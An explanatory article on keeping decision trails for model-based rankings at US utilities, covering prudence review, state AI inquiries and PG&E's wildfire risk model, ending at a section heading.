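# Traceability and decision trails for AI-assisted decisions in public utilities

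## What a utility must be able to show after an AI-assisted decision

A public utility supplies electricity, gas or water over a network that usually has no rival in its area, so in the United States a state public utility commission sets the prices that privately owned utilities may charge and oversees their spending. These companies always have more work waiting than they can pay for in a year, so they have to decide which power line to bury, which water main to dig up and which pole to inspect first. Computer models now produce much of that ranking. Traceability means that somebody outside the company can find out, months or years later, why one option ranked above another and whether the company followed the ranking. This requires a decision trail, which links records of the inputs, the model version, the options, their scores, the uncertainty in those scores, and any changes people made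 afterwards, with their reasons.

### Who pays, and who gets to ask

New York's commission is fairly typical. It regulates electric, gas, water and telecommunication utilities, and by law it must secure safe and reliable service at "just and reasonable rates", according to the New York State Senate's *Public Service Commission’s Proceedings* (2025), the notice of an oversight hearing.

Most of the argument about what is just and reasonable takes place in rate cases. A utility requests higher rates and files evidence of its past and planned spending. The commission's staff review the evidence, as do intervenors, which are other parties to the case, such as a consumer group or an association of factories. Intervenors can put written questions to the company, bring their own experts and cross-examine its witnesses. The commission then issues a written order, which a losing party can challenge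 in court. Money Talks News' *Utilities Have Asked for $23.1 Billion in Rate Hikes so Far* (2026) reports the group PowerLines' total of requests by investor-owned electric and gas utilities in the first nine months of 2026. A case lasts about nine months in Pennsylvania and up to eleven in New York if the parties litigate it. Most states also have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers. Tennessee's can intervene in a case, recommend for or against an increase and join the settlement talks.

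Only some of what people submit counts as evidence. Pennsylvania's commission puts written comments in a folder outside the formal record, but what a customer says at a public input hearing goes into the transcript, which is part of the record. The difference matters because a court will later look only at the record.

When a utility buries a line, it adds the cost to its capital base, and customers repay it over the asset's working life, often several decades, with a return to investors on the unpaid balance. The company's profit comes from that return, which gives managers a reason to prefer construction to work such as trimming trees. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article in an engineering publication, finds the same bias in software purchases, where utilities lean towards systems on their own premises, which they can depreciate,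 even when a cloud service would serve customers better. So when a model ranks an expensive project first, an intervenor has reason to check both whether the model is wrong and whether the company already wanted the project and used the ranking to justify it.

Line hardening is probably the best-known use of such models. A utility in dry country scores each stretch of overhead wire by how likely it is to start a fire and how much harm the fire would do, then buries or insulates the worst stretches. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California does this with a risk model whose documentation is public. Water and gas companies similarly use age, material, soil and past breaks to estimate which main is most likely to fail next. Models also guide inspections. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the New York Power Authority has used AI on drone data to manage the vegetation around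 its lines, and that Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. After a storm, an optimiser (a program that searches for the best sequence within given limits) can propose which damaged circuits crews should repair first.

The number of options can be very large. Exelon, one of the largest American utility owners, expects to deploy a planning platform from Continuum Industries across its utilities. Continuum says its software has screened more than 420,000 miles of infrastructure alternatives. People can have given their full attention to hardly any of those miles.

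Being able to reconstruct a decision matters more for utilities than for most businesses. The practical reason is that a utility's mistakes harm other people, whereas a supermarket chain that opens a shop in the wrong street loses its own money. If a utility buries the wrong line, people who had no say in the decision pay for it, including some who have not yet moved into the area, and the dangerous line stays up in the meantime. The legal reason is how commissions judge old decisions.

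### Prudence, and the Ohio ruling of June 2026

In a prudence review, a regulator judges whether a utility acted reasonably on what it knew, or should have known, at the time. The Ohio Supreme Court discussed this standard at length on 25 June 2026 in *In re OVEC Generational Purchase Rider Audits Required by R.C. 4928.148*, a case about old coal plants, in a unanimous opinion by Shanahan (2026). The case did not involve AI, but a utility's decision based on a ranking model would have to pass the same test.

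The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC), which a group of utilities set up in 1952 to power a uranium-enrichment facility, runs two coal-fired stations. Three Ohio utilities are entitled to a share of the output and must pay the same share of the costs, under an agreement that the parties extended in 2010 to run until June 2040. A 2019 state law let the three companies pass prudent costs on to all their customers and required the commission to check that the costs were prudent. The commission audited the year 2020, held its hearing in the autumn of 2023 and approved all the costs in August 2024. An environmental group and a manufacturers' association, both intervenors, appealed, and the manufacturers wanted the commission to remove nearly $115 million. One of the disputed items was a 2012 coal contract. The final decision on that contract came fourteen years after the decision to sign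 it, and a final decision on a pipe ranking made this year could plausibly take as long.

A decision is prudent if a reasonable person would have made it, given the conditions that the company knew or reasonably should have known about at the time. To apply this test, a reviewer collects the facts available on the date of the decision and asks what a sensible manager would have concluded from them. The reviewer does not consider what happened afterwards.

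Suppose a utility ranks its circuits in 2027 with version 3 of a fire model and buries circuit A before circuit B. In 2029 it installs version 4, which puts B first, and in 2030 B starts a fire. Version 4 did not exist in 2027, so its ranking cannot show that the utility chose badly. Likewise, if version 3 had put B first and the managers had chosen A without giving a reason, a later model that favoured A would not justify their choice. The decision has to be judged on version 3, the data it ran on and what the managers saw.

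Critics can still use the words "should have known" to challenge the decision. If engineers had already complained that version 3 ignored wind, or if another department had better weather data that went unused, relying on version 3 may have been imprudent even in 2027. But an intervenor can argue this only with a record of what version 3 was and what people had written about it. Without that record, the company will tend to rerun the analysis with whatever it has now, and everyone will end up discussing a ranking that played no part in the original decision.

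In Ohio, a utility must prove that its decisions were prudent. Since a 1986 case, the state commission had followed four guidelines from the National Regulatory Research Institute, one of which was a rebuttable presumption of prudence. Opponents therefore had to produce evidence of imprudence before the company had to produce anything. The court rejected that presumption, relying on its own 2012 ruling about Duke Energy Ohio. Duke had asked for roughly $30.7 million for repairs after a major storm stemming from Hurricane Ike, and received about half because the commission found serious problems in its evidence. "Duke had to prove a positive point", the court wrote in that ruling, and the commission could cut the claim if the utility's evidence was "inconclusive or questionable". Some other regulators still presume prudence, but where the Ohio rule applies, a gap in the decision trail counts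 against the utility. A utility that cannot explain why its storm software sent crews to one suburb before another would be in roughly the same position as Duke.

The coal contract survived even though the commission had applied the wrong presumption to it, because the commission had also cited evidence. A witness for AEP Ohio, one of the three companies, testified that the contract came out of competitive bidding in 2012, and the auditor had reviewed extensive data on coal purchases and found nothing imprudent. The error would have been reversible, Shanahan wrote, if the commission had relied only on the presumption, but the evidence made it harmless.

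A credible witness and a competent auditor were enough without an elaborate trail, which seems right for a coal contract. Somebody compared the bids, and a colleague can describe how buying worked and what the market looked like. A model ranking is harder to defend this way because no person put the ten thousand pipe segments in order. A witness can testify that the company used the model and that the model had a good reputation, but cannot say from memory why segment 4,117 ranked above segment 4,118, so a utility that loses the calculation has no other account of the ranking.

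The intervenors lost several points because they did not support them with citations. The manufacturers' association complained that the audit reports were full of gaps but never cited the reports, each more than 100 pages long. Its only citation to the hearing transcript was to a page that did not contain the testimony it described. It also objected that the commission had excluded an excerpt from a market report, which it offered as a sign that one of the stations might close early. The report had apparently never entered the record, so the court could not tell whether it mattered. Ohio's highest court does not reweigh the facts in these appeals, and the law on commission orders requires only enough of a record for the court to see how the commission reached its decision. The court will not look for the inputs and scores behind a ranking if they are not in that record.

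The ruling also bears on software that a utility rents. The commission had reasoned that the three companies could not have acted imprudently over how the OVEC plants ran, because each had only one vote on the committee that set the policy. The court treated this as an error because the statute required the commission to judge the companies' actions, and a lack of final control did not exempt them. The holding rests on the wording of one Ohio law, since repealed, so it should not be expected to settle a dispute about software. Still, EEPower notes that most utilities license their AI models from vendors, and a utility that defends a decision by saying the vendor's model ranked it that way seems to be making a similar excuse.

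### A trail and a log

Most companies that run models at all keep an activity log, a time-stamped list of system events. It is easy to mistake one for a decision trail, and an invented example shows the difference. A water company's log reads as follows:

- 3 March, 01:12: risk job starts.
- 3 March, 01:49: risk job ends, 8,412 mains scored.
- 4 March, 10:05: planner opens results.
- 18 March, 16:30: planner exports a list of 40 projects.
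- 2 April, 09:20: manager approves the list.

Two years later, a main in Mill Street that was not on the replacement list bursts and floods a school. The residents want to know why the company replaced a main in Park Road instead. The log is accurate, but it doesn't explain the choice, because it shows only that a model ran and that a manager clicked a button.

The trail for the same decision would show that on 3 March the asset database listed the Mill Street main as ductile iron from 1988. The pipe was in fact cast iron from 1954. A repair crew had reported this the previous autumn, but nobody entered the correction until June. The trail would also hold the two scores, 71 for Park Road and 64 for Mill Street, with their overlapping error ranges. A note from the planner would explain that a third main, which scored higher than either, was struck out because the city was going to dig up that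 street the following year. Residents could then argue about whether the company should have known the pipe's age in March, since it already had the crew's report. That is the question of prudence, and the log did not contain the information needed to raise it.

An industry article in EEPower comes close to this distinction. It separates decision logs, which record which inputs drove a given output, from disclosure of a model's architecture or training data, and argues that accountability requires only the logs. It also proposes human authority over every action that changes the state of the grid, backed by a complete and tamper-proof audit trail. That rule is sensible for control software, which opens and closes switches in real time, but it fits capital planning less well. A ranking initially changes only a budget, and digging starts a year later with a manager's signature. A company could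 satisfy the rule with that signature and still be unable to explain the order of the list.

The article's limit on disclosure is also harder to apply than it looks. Under that limit, regulators need to know what a system does, what authority it has and how it has performed, but not how it is built. However, if the weight a company gives to fires over outages decides which circuit comes first, that weight is both part of the reason for the ranking and part of how the model is built. California's rules, for example, give parties to a case access to the computer models behind a utility's evidence.

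A reviewer who wants to reconstruct a ranking has to get answers to these questions:

- What went into the model? This means the data as they stood on the day, mistakes included. The corrected database of a year later is no use for judging Mill Street.
- Which model ran? A name is too little, since utilities retrain and adjust their models between planning rounds. EEPower compares the discipline to what grid engineers already do for protection relays (the devices that cut off a faulty line), where every change of setting goes into a change log.
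- What else was considered? Options can drop out before anyone scores them, for cost or because a permit looks difficult, and a list of winners carries no sign of this.
- Why this order? Residents of Mill Street do not much care why Park Road scored 71. They want to know what put it above their own street.
- How sure was the ranking? If the fortieth and forty-first projects differ by less than the model's error, then the budget drew the line between them and the model had little to do with it.
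- Who changed it, and for what reason? The OVEC case has a decent example of an answer. The plants normally ran whatever the market price, a "must-run" policy. From 14 April to 30 June 2020 the operating committee let most of them run only when it paid. The commission could point to the dates, the unanimous vote, the reason for the switch (the collapse in market conditions during the pandemic) and the reason for switching back (obligations under coal contracts), and the auditor could assess the decision to switch on its merits.

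A log can help with the second question and with half of the last one, the "who".

### Where regulators stand

American commissions have only just begun to ask utilities about AI, and so far they are asking which systems exist. According to EEPower, no federal rulebook is on the way, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, work by consensus, and consensus on AI in operations is years off. Until then, any rules would have to come from the states.

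The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) acted first, on 24 March 2026, when commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a docket (a formal file for a proceeding) on how AI could help deliver energy and water. She asked electric and gas companies and the larger water companies to describe their use of AI in operations, including planning and forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases, and promised a workshop before the end of the year. In the commission's statement she "requests" that they take part, although EEPower describes the docket as "directing" utilities to give details. The statement is mostly about the efficiencies and benefits that AI might bring, and its closest reference to risk is a phrase about using AI "in a secure manner".

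New York's proceeding imposes stronger requirements. On 17 September 2026 the Public Service Commission voted to order the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, by mid-November. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) quotes National Grid, one of the utilities, as promising to "provide the inventory requested". According to Utility Dive, utilities must file a complete inventory of AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The order defines an AI system as any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include a plain statistical model that ranks pipes, which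 matters because much of the software behind capital plans is older and simpler than the chatbots that worry the public.

The New York regulators cited the dangers of AI, including hallucinations (false model output that appears factual), bias, a lack of transparency, misconfiguration and cyberattacks. They also acknowledged that they did not know how widely the state's utilities use AI. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

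In Connecticut the push came from outside the regulator. In October 2026 the attorney general, William Tong, and the consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority for a review. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools, and that they want an "extensive" look at electric, gas and water systems. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* adds that the petition requests details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern its use, and information on outside vendors. Of the three proceedings, this one comes nearest to the reviewer's last question, since it covers people as well as software. But the request is for information about each system, so a utility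 could properly answer that a planner reviews the output without disclosing that a planner struck out one main in March, or why.

An inventory of systems does not record individual decisions. The water company's entry might read "Pipe-failure model, licensed from a vendor, informs the replacement programme, staff review all results." Even if that were all accurate, the residents of Mill Street would learn nothing from it about Park Road. Policies and protocols are not enough either, because they describe what the company intends to do every time, while a prudence review examines what it did in a particular case.

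The inventories are still worth having, because a utility cannot keep a trail for a model it does not know it is running. According to the EEPower article, most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, inside vendors' platforms and analytics tools with no single owner. The article also warns against detailed technical rules, because AI changes in months while rulemaking takes years, and prefers principles such as human authority and auditability. That worry applies less to the reviewer's questions than to most technical requirements, since "what else was considered?" means the same thing for a spreadsheet as for a neural network. Until a commission puts questions like these into a rule, each utility decides what to keep from this year's rankings, and the reviews that need those records may be a decade away.

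## How a model turns data into a ranking: PG&E's wildfire risk model

The documentation for PG&E's wildfire model is public, so an outsider can trace a ranking from the raw data to the final list and see where someone's choice could have put one power line ahead of another.

The Wildfire Distribution Risk Model (WDRM) covers the distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that brings power from substations to customers. According to PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024), it predicts the relative risk that each part of the overhead network will start a wildfire during one season, from 1 June to 30 November. PG&E uses the results in several programmes, including those that trim trees, replace poles, bury lines, and harden overhead lines with insulated wire and stronger poles. PG&E built version 4 to support its wildfire plan for 2026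 to 2028, and an internal steering committee approved it on 11 January 2024.

At its centre is one multiplication, which the model repeats for every piece of equipment and every location:

risk = p(outage) × p(ignition given outage) × consequence

The first term is the likelihood of a fault on the line during the season. The second is the likelihood that such a fault starts a fire, and the third is how bad a fire starting there would probably be.

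### From a fault to a fire

The first term comes from 23 event models, each of which predicts one kind of trouble. Fourteen cover equipment problems, such as a failed fuse or a downed wire. The other nine cover things that hit the line, with three models each for animals, vegetation, and what PG&E calls third parties, which include vehicles and balloons.

Most of the equipment models use XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. For the contact models, PG&E's *RaDA Modeling Algorithms and Methodologies Version 1 Documentation* (2024) recommends MaxEnt, which computer scientists developed to map where an animal or plant species is likely to live. MaxEnt lays a grid of 100-metre squares, which PG&E calls pixels, over the network and compares the squares where past events happened with all the others. The output is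 only relative, so the modellers scale it until the total matches the number of events in past seasons.

Both methods learn from old outage reports, so the final ranking depends partly on what repair crews wrote down years ago. PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024) notes that the recorded cause of an outage might not be updated after the first troubleshooter's review. For version 4, the team went back through repair records and field notes to correct the causes. These corrections can change a ranking because each programme adds up only some of the 23 models. The hardening programme uses 21, leaving out leaking transformers and electrical failures of poles and other supports, while the tree programme uses only the three vegetation models. If a reviewer moves an old outage from one cause to another, the risk it implies can move from one programme's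 list to another's.

A second choice was to remove the effect of an existing safety measure from the training data. PG&E's Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings cut the power within a tenth of a second when equipment detects a threat. This causes more outages and fewer fires, which distorts the history that the models learn from. PG&E estimated the effect from a trial on 160 circuits between 28 July and 23 October 2021. With the effect removed, the scores describe how dangerous a line would be without the fast settings. That is a reasonable basis for deciding what to rebuild, since the settings are not always on. But the scores overstate the present danger of lines where the settings work very well, and finding out which line was most dangerous last summer would take another calculation.

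One more model then calculates the second term for all 23 kinds of event from the predicted outages and environmental conditions. PG&E rates most of the event models strong or adequate and a few poor, and the results from all of them go into the same sums.

### From a fire to a number

To estimate the harm, PG&E uses fire simulations from the software vendor Technosylva. Each simulation starts an imaginary fire at a particular place and date and calculates where it would spread, based on the vegetation, terrain, weather and buildings. *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a staff draft from California's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, reports that PG&E takes the weather from 571 "worst weather days" between 2003 and 2022, and that utilities' own experts select such days. PG&E then trains its consequence model on records of real fires, with the simulations among the inputs,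 and adjusts the result for how easily people could escape (egress) and for the effect of firefighting (suppression).

The model simulated each fire for 8 hours in version 3 and for 24 hours in version 4. The change raises the scores of lines far upwind of houses, because the shorter simulation leaves out the damage from a fire that reaches a town in its tenth hour.

The model estimates acres burned, buildings damaged and probable deaths. To produce a ranking, PG&E combines these into one value with a multi-attribute value function, a formula that puts different kinds of harm on one scale. The weights in such a formula can change the ranking, as a simple weighted sum with invented numbers shows. Suppose the formula gives one point per 1,000 acres, one point per ten buildings and 50 points per death. A fire in remote forest burns 30,000 acres and 20 buildings, with an expected 0.1 deaths,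 and scores 30 + 2 + 5 = 37. A fire near a town burns 2,000 acres and 100 buildings, with an expected 0.4 deaths, and scores 2 + 10 + 20 = 32. If the weight on deaths doubles to 100, the forest fire scores 42 and the town fire 52, so the town fire ranks first. The function comes from PG&E's enterprise risk department, outside the team that builds the model, and the company revised it for version 4.

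The ranking also depends on which fire is counted, since the same spark does different damage on different days. California's utilities commission requires utilities to use the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all outcomes, and lets them add an analysis of the extremes. PG&E has reported expected values, while Southern California Edison has used the maximum over its selected days. A place where fires are always fairly bad can rank higher by average, and lower by maximum, than a place where most fires stay small but one in a hundred destroys a town. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board staff recommend that regulators require utilities to rank their circuits both ways and compare the lists. San Diego Gas & Electric told the staff that adding more extreme scenarios would probably change its expected values very little. If the same is true of PG&E, the decision to average affects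 its ranking more than the exact choice of 571 days does.

The simulations are least reliable in the weather that causes the worst fires. The spread equations that utilities rely on come from laboratory tests with winds below 12 miles an hour, which correspond to about 30 in the field, and they don't explicitly account for flying embers. Gusts came close to 100 miles an hour during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The staff therefore advise caution with the scores, particularly as absolute quantities, for example when a utility compares the risk a project removes with its cost. An error that inflates every score by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking, but one that is larger in windy canyons than elsewhere can.

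### Adding up to a segment

A single pixel is too small an area for planning work such as burying power lines, so PG&E's planners work in circuit segments. Each segment runs from one protective device, such as a circuit breaker that can cut off a fault, to the next. The network has about 11,800 segments, which PG&E describes as an artificial planning construct. Adding a protective device can split a segment in two, which changes its length and score even though the wire and trees stay the same. Version 4 of the model uses the grid as PG&E's records showed it on 1 January 2023.

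A segment's risk is the sum of the risks of its equipment and of every pixel it crosses. Where two segments cross the same pixel, each gets half of that pixel's risk, even if one runs the full width of the pixel and the other only clips a corner. This keeps the total for the network the same. Version 3 also split equipment risk equally, so a sound transformer on one line could take on part of the risk of a defective one on a neighbouring line. Version 4 mostly traces each piece of equipment to its own segment, and divides the risk equally only where segments share a pole. This is an improvement, and it must have changed the relative ranking of some neighbouring segments.

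PG&E notes that the model always lacks risk values for a small number of assets and locations because some records are faulty or don't match each other. If the sum for a segment skips a missing value, the segment looks safer than it is.

PG&E also calculates an effective consequence for each segment, because consequence differs between the segment's pixels. It divides the segment's total risk by its total probability of ignition. In an invented example, a segment crosses two pixels. The first has an ignition probability of 0.006 and a consequence of 150, so its risk is 0.90. The second has a probability of 0.004 and a consequence of 25, so its risk is 0.10. The total risk is 1.00 and the total probability is 0.010, so the effective consequence is 100. A plain average of the two consequences would be 87.5, which would understate the risk because the pixel with the higher consequence is also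 the one where ignition is more likely.

### Total risk or risk per mile

We will call that segment A and compare it with a segment B. All the figures here are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| p(outage) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| p(ignition given outage) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Consequence | 100 | 90 |
| Total risk | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Miles of overhead line | 10 | 6 |
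| Risk per mile | 0.100 | 0.135 |

On total risk A comes first. Divide by length and B comes first, with the same data, the same model and the same scores.

Dividing risk by length makes sense to a planner because the cost of burying a line depends heavily on its length. If the budget covers ten miles, the company can bury all of A and remove 1.00 of risk, or bury all of B and four miles of A and remove 0.81 + 0.40 = 1.21, assuming A's risk is spread evenly along the line. But A is still the line more likely to start a disastrous fire, which matters to someone who lives beside it. A record that holds only the scores does not show whether the company was looking for the most dangerous line or the most risk it could remove within its budget.

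Version 3 of PG&E's model ranked segments by mean risk, and version 4 ranks them by risk per mile of primary overhead conductor, the higher-voltage wire on a distribution line. PG&E's one-sentence explanation is that the teams that plan hardening and undergrounding asked for the change. Those teams use the list, and their request makes sense for the reason above. But the list also justifies their projects, so an intervenor would want to see the request itself and a comparison of the two rankings.

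Dividing by length can give a very short segment a high risk per mile even though burying it would remove hardly any risk. If a 20-metre segment shares a pixel with a longer one and the pixel's risk is 0.02, the short segment gets half, 0.01. Twenty metres is about 0.012 miles, so its risk per mile is roughly 0.8, six times that of B.

### The regulator's correction

PG&E filed its 2026–2028 wildfire plan on 4 April 2025 with the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, the state agency that reviews utilities' wildfire plans. One table in the plan listed the riskiest circuit segments by overall risk, and another showed how much planned work would reduce that risk. On 27 June the agency issued a revision notice that included a critical issue titled "Project prioritization is not properly represented". An attachment PG&E had provided in reply to an earlier data request showed that it set priorities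 by risk per mile, a mismatch that someone reading only the plan could not have noticed. The agency ordered PG&E to make the two tables consistent with the attachment.

The top-ranked segments in the corrected tables are oddly short. In its response of 9 September, PG&E (2025) ranked a segment called Dunbar 11034882 first, with a score of 176.19. Its length is listed as 0.00 miles, which after rounding means less than about 26 feet. The next three segments are 0.01 miles or shorter. Nearly all of the score for each of these four comes from the harm caused by deliberate power shutoffs in dangerous weather, and wildfire contributes only 0.18 of Dunbar's 176.19. The first segment that ranks high because of wildfire is fifth, and it is 0.12 miles long. The agency's guidelines also call for each segment's share of the cumulative total. When that total is a sum of risk per mile, a few tiny segments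 make up a disproportionate share of it. Dunbar and the second segment account for 8.28 percent.

PG&E states beside both tables that it does not use them to set priorities. Each programme makes its own list. The hardening programme ranks by wildfire risk per mile but leaves out segments so short that dividing by their length "artificially" inflates their score. The second table supports this, as Dunbar's score stays at 176.19 through 2028 because the only work planned there is tree patrols.

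The agency was right that the original tables misdescribed how PG&E ranks its work, but the corrected tables are a poor guide to danger, as PG&E says. In the plan's second volume of 30 December, PG&E (2025) printed a list by total risk next to a list by risk per mile, but its hardening planners work from neither. Reconstructing the planners' list would require the rule for short segments, and PG&E does not specify what length counts as "very short". Energy Safety (2026) approved the plan on 5 February 2026, and the ranking tables are not among the areas for improvement named in its announcement.

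### What moved between version 3 and version 4

Version 1 of the model, from 2017, was an Excel workbook that scored whole circuits and long segments, and it guided crews' work from 2019 to 2021. Version 2 added the 100-metre pixels and Technosylva's simulations, with separate models for vegetation and for the wires. Version 3 supported the 2023 plan and had 17 event models.

Version 4 spreads the risk over more miles of line. In the High Fire Threat District, the areas that the state utilities commission has marked as having elevated wildfire risk, version 3 placed 80 percent of the risk on 10,000 miles. For version 4, the executive summary of PG&E's documentation gives 14,600 miles and the results chapter gives 14,400. The discrepancy is small compared with the change between versions, but an intervenor citing the version 4 figure has to choose one of the two.

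The location of the highest-ranked segments also changed between versions. Version 3 put a very high concentration of its top 1 percent of segments in the western Sierras, where El Dorado County held by far the largest share. In version 4, El Dorado still comes first, but several counties are close behind, and Sonoma and Fresno gained noticeably. The western Sierras fell in relative terms while the coastal mountains rose. A Sierra foothill line once described to residents as among the most dangerous in the system may well have dropped down the list, although nothing had happened to it.

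PG&E attributes most of this reordering to the consequence model, and in large part to the new adjustments for escape and firefighting. A year later, while defending its engineers' practice of checking escape routes themselves, street by street, the company told Energy Safety that the escape information in its cost-benefit figures was "very high-level, often stopping at the city or county level". So one of the adjustments that did most to reorder the map uses data that is, by PG&E's own account, too coarse to describe a particular road. It may still be better than ignoring escape altogether, as version 3 did.

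Ignition probabilities also changed. PG&E reports that their range grew more than tenfold, which gives them a larger influence on segment ranks than before. The two accounts are consistent, because the chance of starting a fire has more effect on the order when the harm from a fire varies less between places.

### Whether old work plans go out of date

PG&E says that work plans made with one version of the model "do not become outdated or incorrect" when the next one comes out. It argues that all the versions are statistical predictions, and that two versions can predict about equally well even if the later one is better at identifying particular causes.

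This is right for work already done, and it follows from the prudence standard. It also makes practical sense, because a buried line takes years to design and permit, and a utility that redid its plans after every release would finish very little.

The argument is weaker for work that hasn't started. PG&E says in the same document that version 4 predicted historical fires "significantly" better than version 3. If so, the two versions were not equally accurate, at least on consequence, which is the part that moved the most risk. Even models that catch the same share of past fires can rank a Sierra canyon and a coastal ridge differently. PG&E makes a new decision each year that it keeps a project in the queue on a version 3 score, and once version 4 exists, managers know or should know its result. They may still have good reason to continue, such as permits in hand or a crew already in the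 area. A reviewer would need to see which version put each project on the list and whether anyone reconsidered the project when the next version arrived.

The consultancy E3 reviewed an earlier release of the model in Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues' *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (2021). When E3 later reviewed version 4, it advised PG&E to build uncertainty into the outputs "to stabilize results".

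PG&E used to release a new version of the model every year, and now intends to time releases to its wildfire plan filings. PG&E's *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents*, a web page with filings up to August 2026, still lists nothing newer than the version 4 documentation. *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Quarterly Notification* (2026), the first progress report since the approval, lists 62 commitments under the plan. The work runs to the end of 2028, so unless PG&E updates the model before then, some of it will follow a ranking of the grid as it stood six years earlier.

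## Recording the inputs and the model version

By the end of 2028, PG&E will have replaced many of the poles on the map used for its version 4 ranking and corrected some of the map's errors. To check the ranking, a reviewer needs the original map, including its errors, and a record of everything done to the data to produce the scores.

### A copy of the grid on one day

The usual method is a snapshot. On the first of each month, PG&E archives the datasets that define its circuit segments, along with the other source data for its risk models. When the modelling team starts a new set of models, it takes all the data from the same date because the datasets refer to each other. One dataset lists the protective devices, and another, called the trace table, holds millions of links between pieces of equipment. If the team used the device list from March and the trace table from May, equipment behind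 a device installed in April would not belong to any segment.

The stretch of line that a segment name covers can also change over time. PG&E names each segment by joining the circuit name to the operating number of the protective device, so device 19612 on the circuit El Dorado PH 2101 gives the segment "El Dorado PH 210119612". If engineers later insert another device halfway along, the old name may cover only half of the line, and someone who looks up a 2023 score on a 2026 map could find the same name on a different stretch of wire. PG&E therefore stores the map date with each model's results and advises staff to check it before they merge the results with other data.

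### What happens to the data on the way in

A snapshot of the equipment database contains only some of the model's inputs. Many inputs are derived variables, which modellers calculate from other data. One example is a transformer's peak load averaged over the past 12 months. That average changes every month, so a company has to keep either the value it used or the readings it was calculated from.

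PG&E's outage count, corrected for its fast safety settings, is another derived value. PG&E divides the number of outages it observed by 1 + f × α, where f is the share of fire-season days with the settings on and α is the estimated increase in outages on those days. In PG&E's example, 10 outages with f = 0.15 and α = 0.1 become 9.852. A later analysis could revise the estimate of α, so the record needs to include the observed count, f and α as well as the result.

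Missing values can have a much larger effect. The *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025), by PG&E's outside safety monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, lists age as the strongest predictor in version 4 for fuses and for the structural failure of poles. PG&E tracks the age of about 5.19 million pieces of equipment and does not know it for about 620,000. In its separate model for high-voltage transmission lines, the company replaces a missing age with that of the oldest equipment on the same segment. An outside review in July 2024 found that this model predicted more outages than had occurred, and the monitor attributes part of the excess to these cautious ages.

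A fill rule like this can reorder a list. In the earlier example, segment A has a risk of 0.100 per mile and segment B has 0.135. Suppose 40 of A's 250 poles have no recorded age and the modellers gave them an average age. If treating such a pole as old adds 0.002 to its expected outages, switching to the oldest-equipment rule raises A's first term from 0.20 to 0.28. A's total risk becomes 0.28 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.40, or 0.140 per mile, and A now ranks above B even though there is no new information about its poles. The record should therefore mark each filled value and name the rule that filled it. It should also list anything the software left out. MaxEnt, the program behind the vegetation and animal models, reports past events that it dropped for lack of data, while XGBoost accepts blanks and handles them internally.

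For the same reason, the record should include weights and settings, such as the weights in the value function, the list of event models that a programme adds up, and the rule for very short segments.

The utility should keep each vendor data file as it arrived, with the delivery date and the vendor's version number. PG&E used fire modelling from REAX before switching to Technosylva, so "fire simulation" can refer to different products in records a few years apart.

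"Version 4" is also not specific enough to identify the model that ran. The steering committee approved the fourth release candidate, so a record should name that build. Smaller releases can change results substantially. When PG&E moved its transmission model from version 2.0 to 2.1, the number of lines containing the riskiest tenth of structures in the fire-threat areas fell from 345 to 210, according to Filsinger Energy Partners. PG&E intends to keep making interim changes between main releases.

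The software libraries need version numbers too. PG&E's methods document lists XGBoost 1.7.6 as the version in use "as of document publication" in August 2024, seven months after the committee approved the model. It gives no version for MaxEnt or for scikit-learn, the library used for the ignition model. The documentation is also inconsistent in places. A summary table gives 56.4 leaking transformers in an average season, but the section on that model gives 113, which its yearly counts support. PG&E wrote these documents for lay readers, and they work well for that purpose, but a reviewer needs identifiers that the software recorded automatically when it ran.

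### Two dates for every fact

A snapshot preserves what the database held on one day. A reviewer may also want to know what the utility learned afterwards, and when. Bitemporal storage records this by giving each entry two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the utility recorded it. To correct an entry, the utility adds a new one and marks the old one as superseded, without editing its contents.

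Suppose a utility ranks its segments on 15 January 2027. Its database lists a pole on segment A as installed in 1998. On 3 September a clerk corrects the year to 1961.

| Entry | True from | Recorded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole installed in 1998 | 1998 | 14 May 2009 | 3 September 2027 |
| Pole installed in 1961 | 1961 | 3 September 2027 | still current |

A query now has to give two dates. A query for the pole that stood there on 15 January 2027, using the records of that day, returns the 1998 pole, which is the record the model used. The same query using today's records returns the 1961 pole. A prudence review starts from the first answer. If the utility replaces the pole in February 2028, it adds a third entry that is true from that month, and both answers about January 2027 stay the same. An ordinary database overwrites the year for both corrections and replacements, so the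 two look alike.

The recording date may still be later than the date somebody at the company found out, as with the water main in Mill Street. So the entry also needs the date of the crew's observation, which most forms already have a field for.

PG&E's monthly snapshots do part of this job. Comparing consecutive snapshots shows which entries changed that month, which is precise enough for a list used for three years. Storing two dates with each entry is more useful for the period between the snapshot and the decision. The equipment data for version 4 were already a year old when the committee approved the model. The two dates would let a reviewer list every correction PG&E recorded in that year and see how many affected the segments near the top of the list.

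### The chain behind one score

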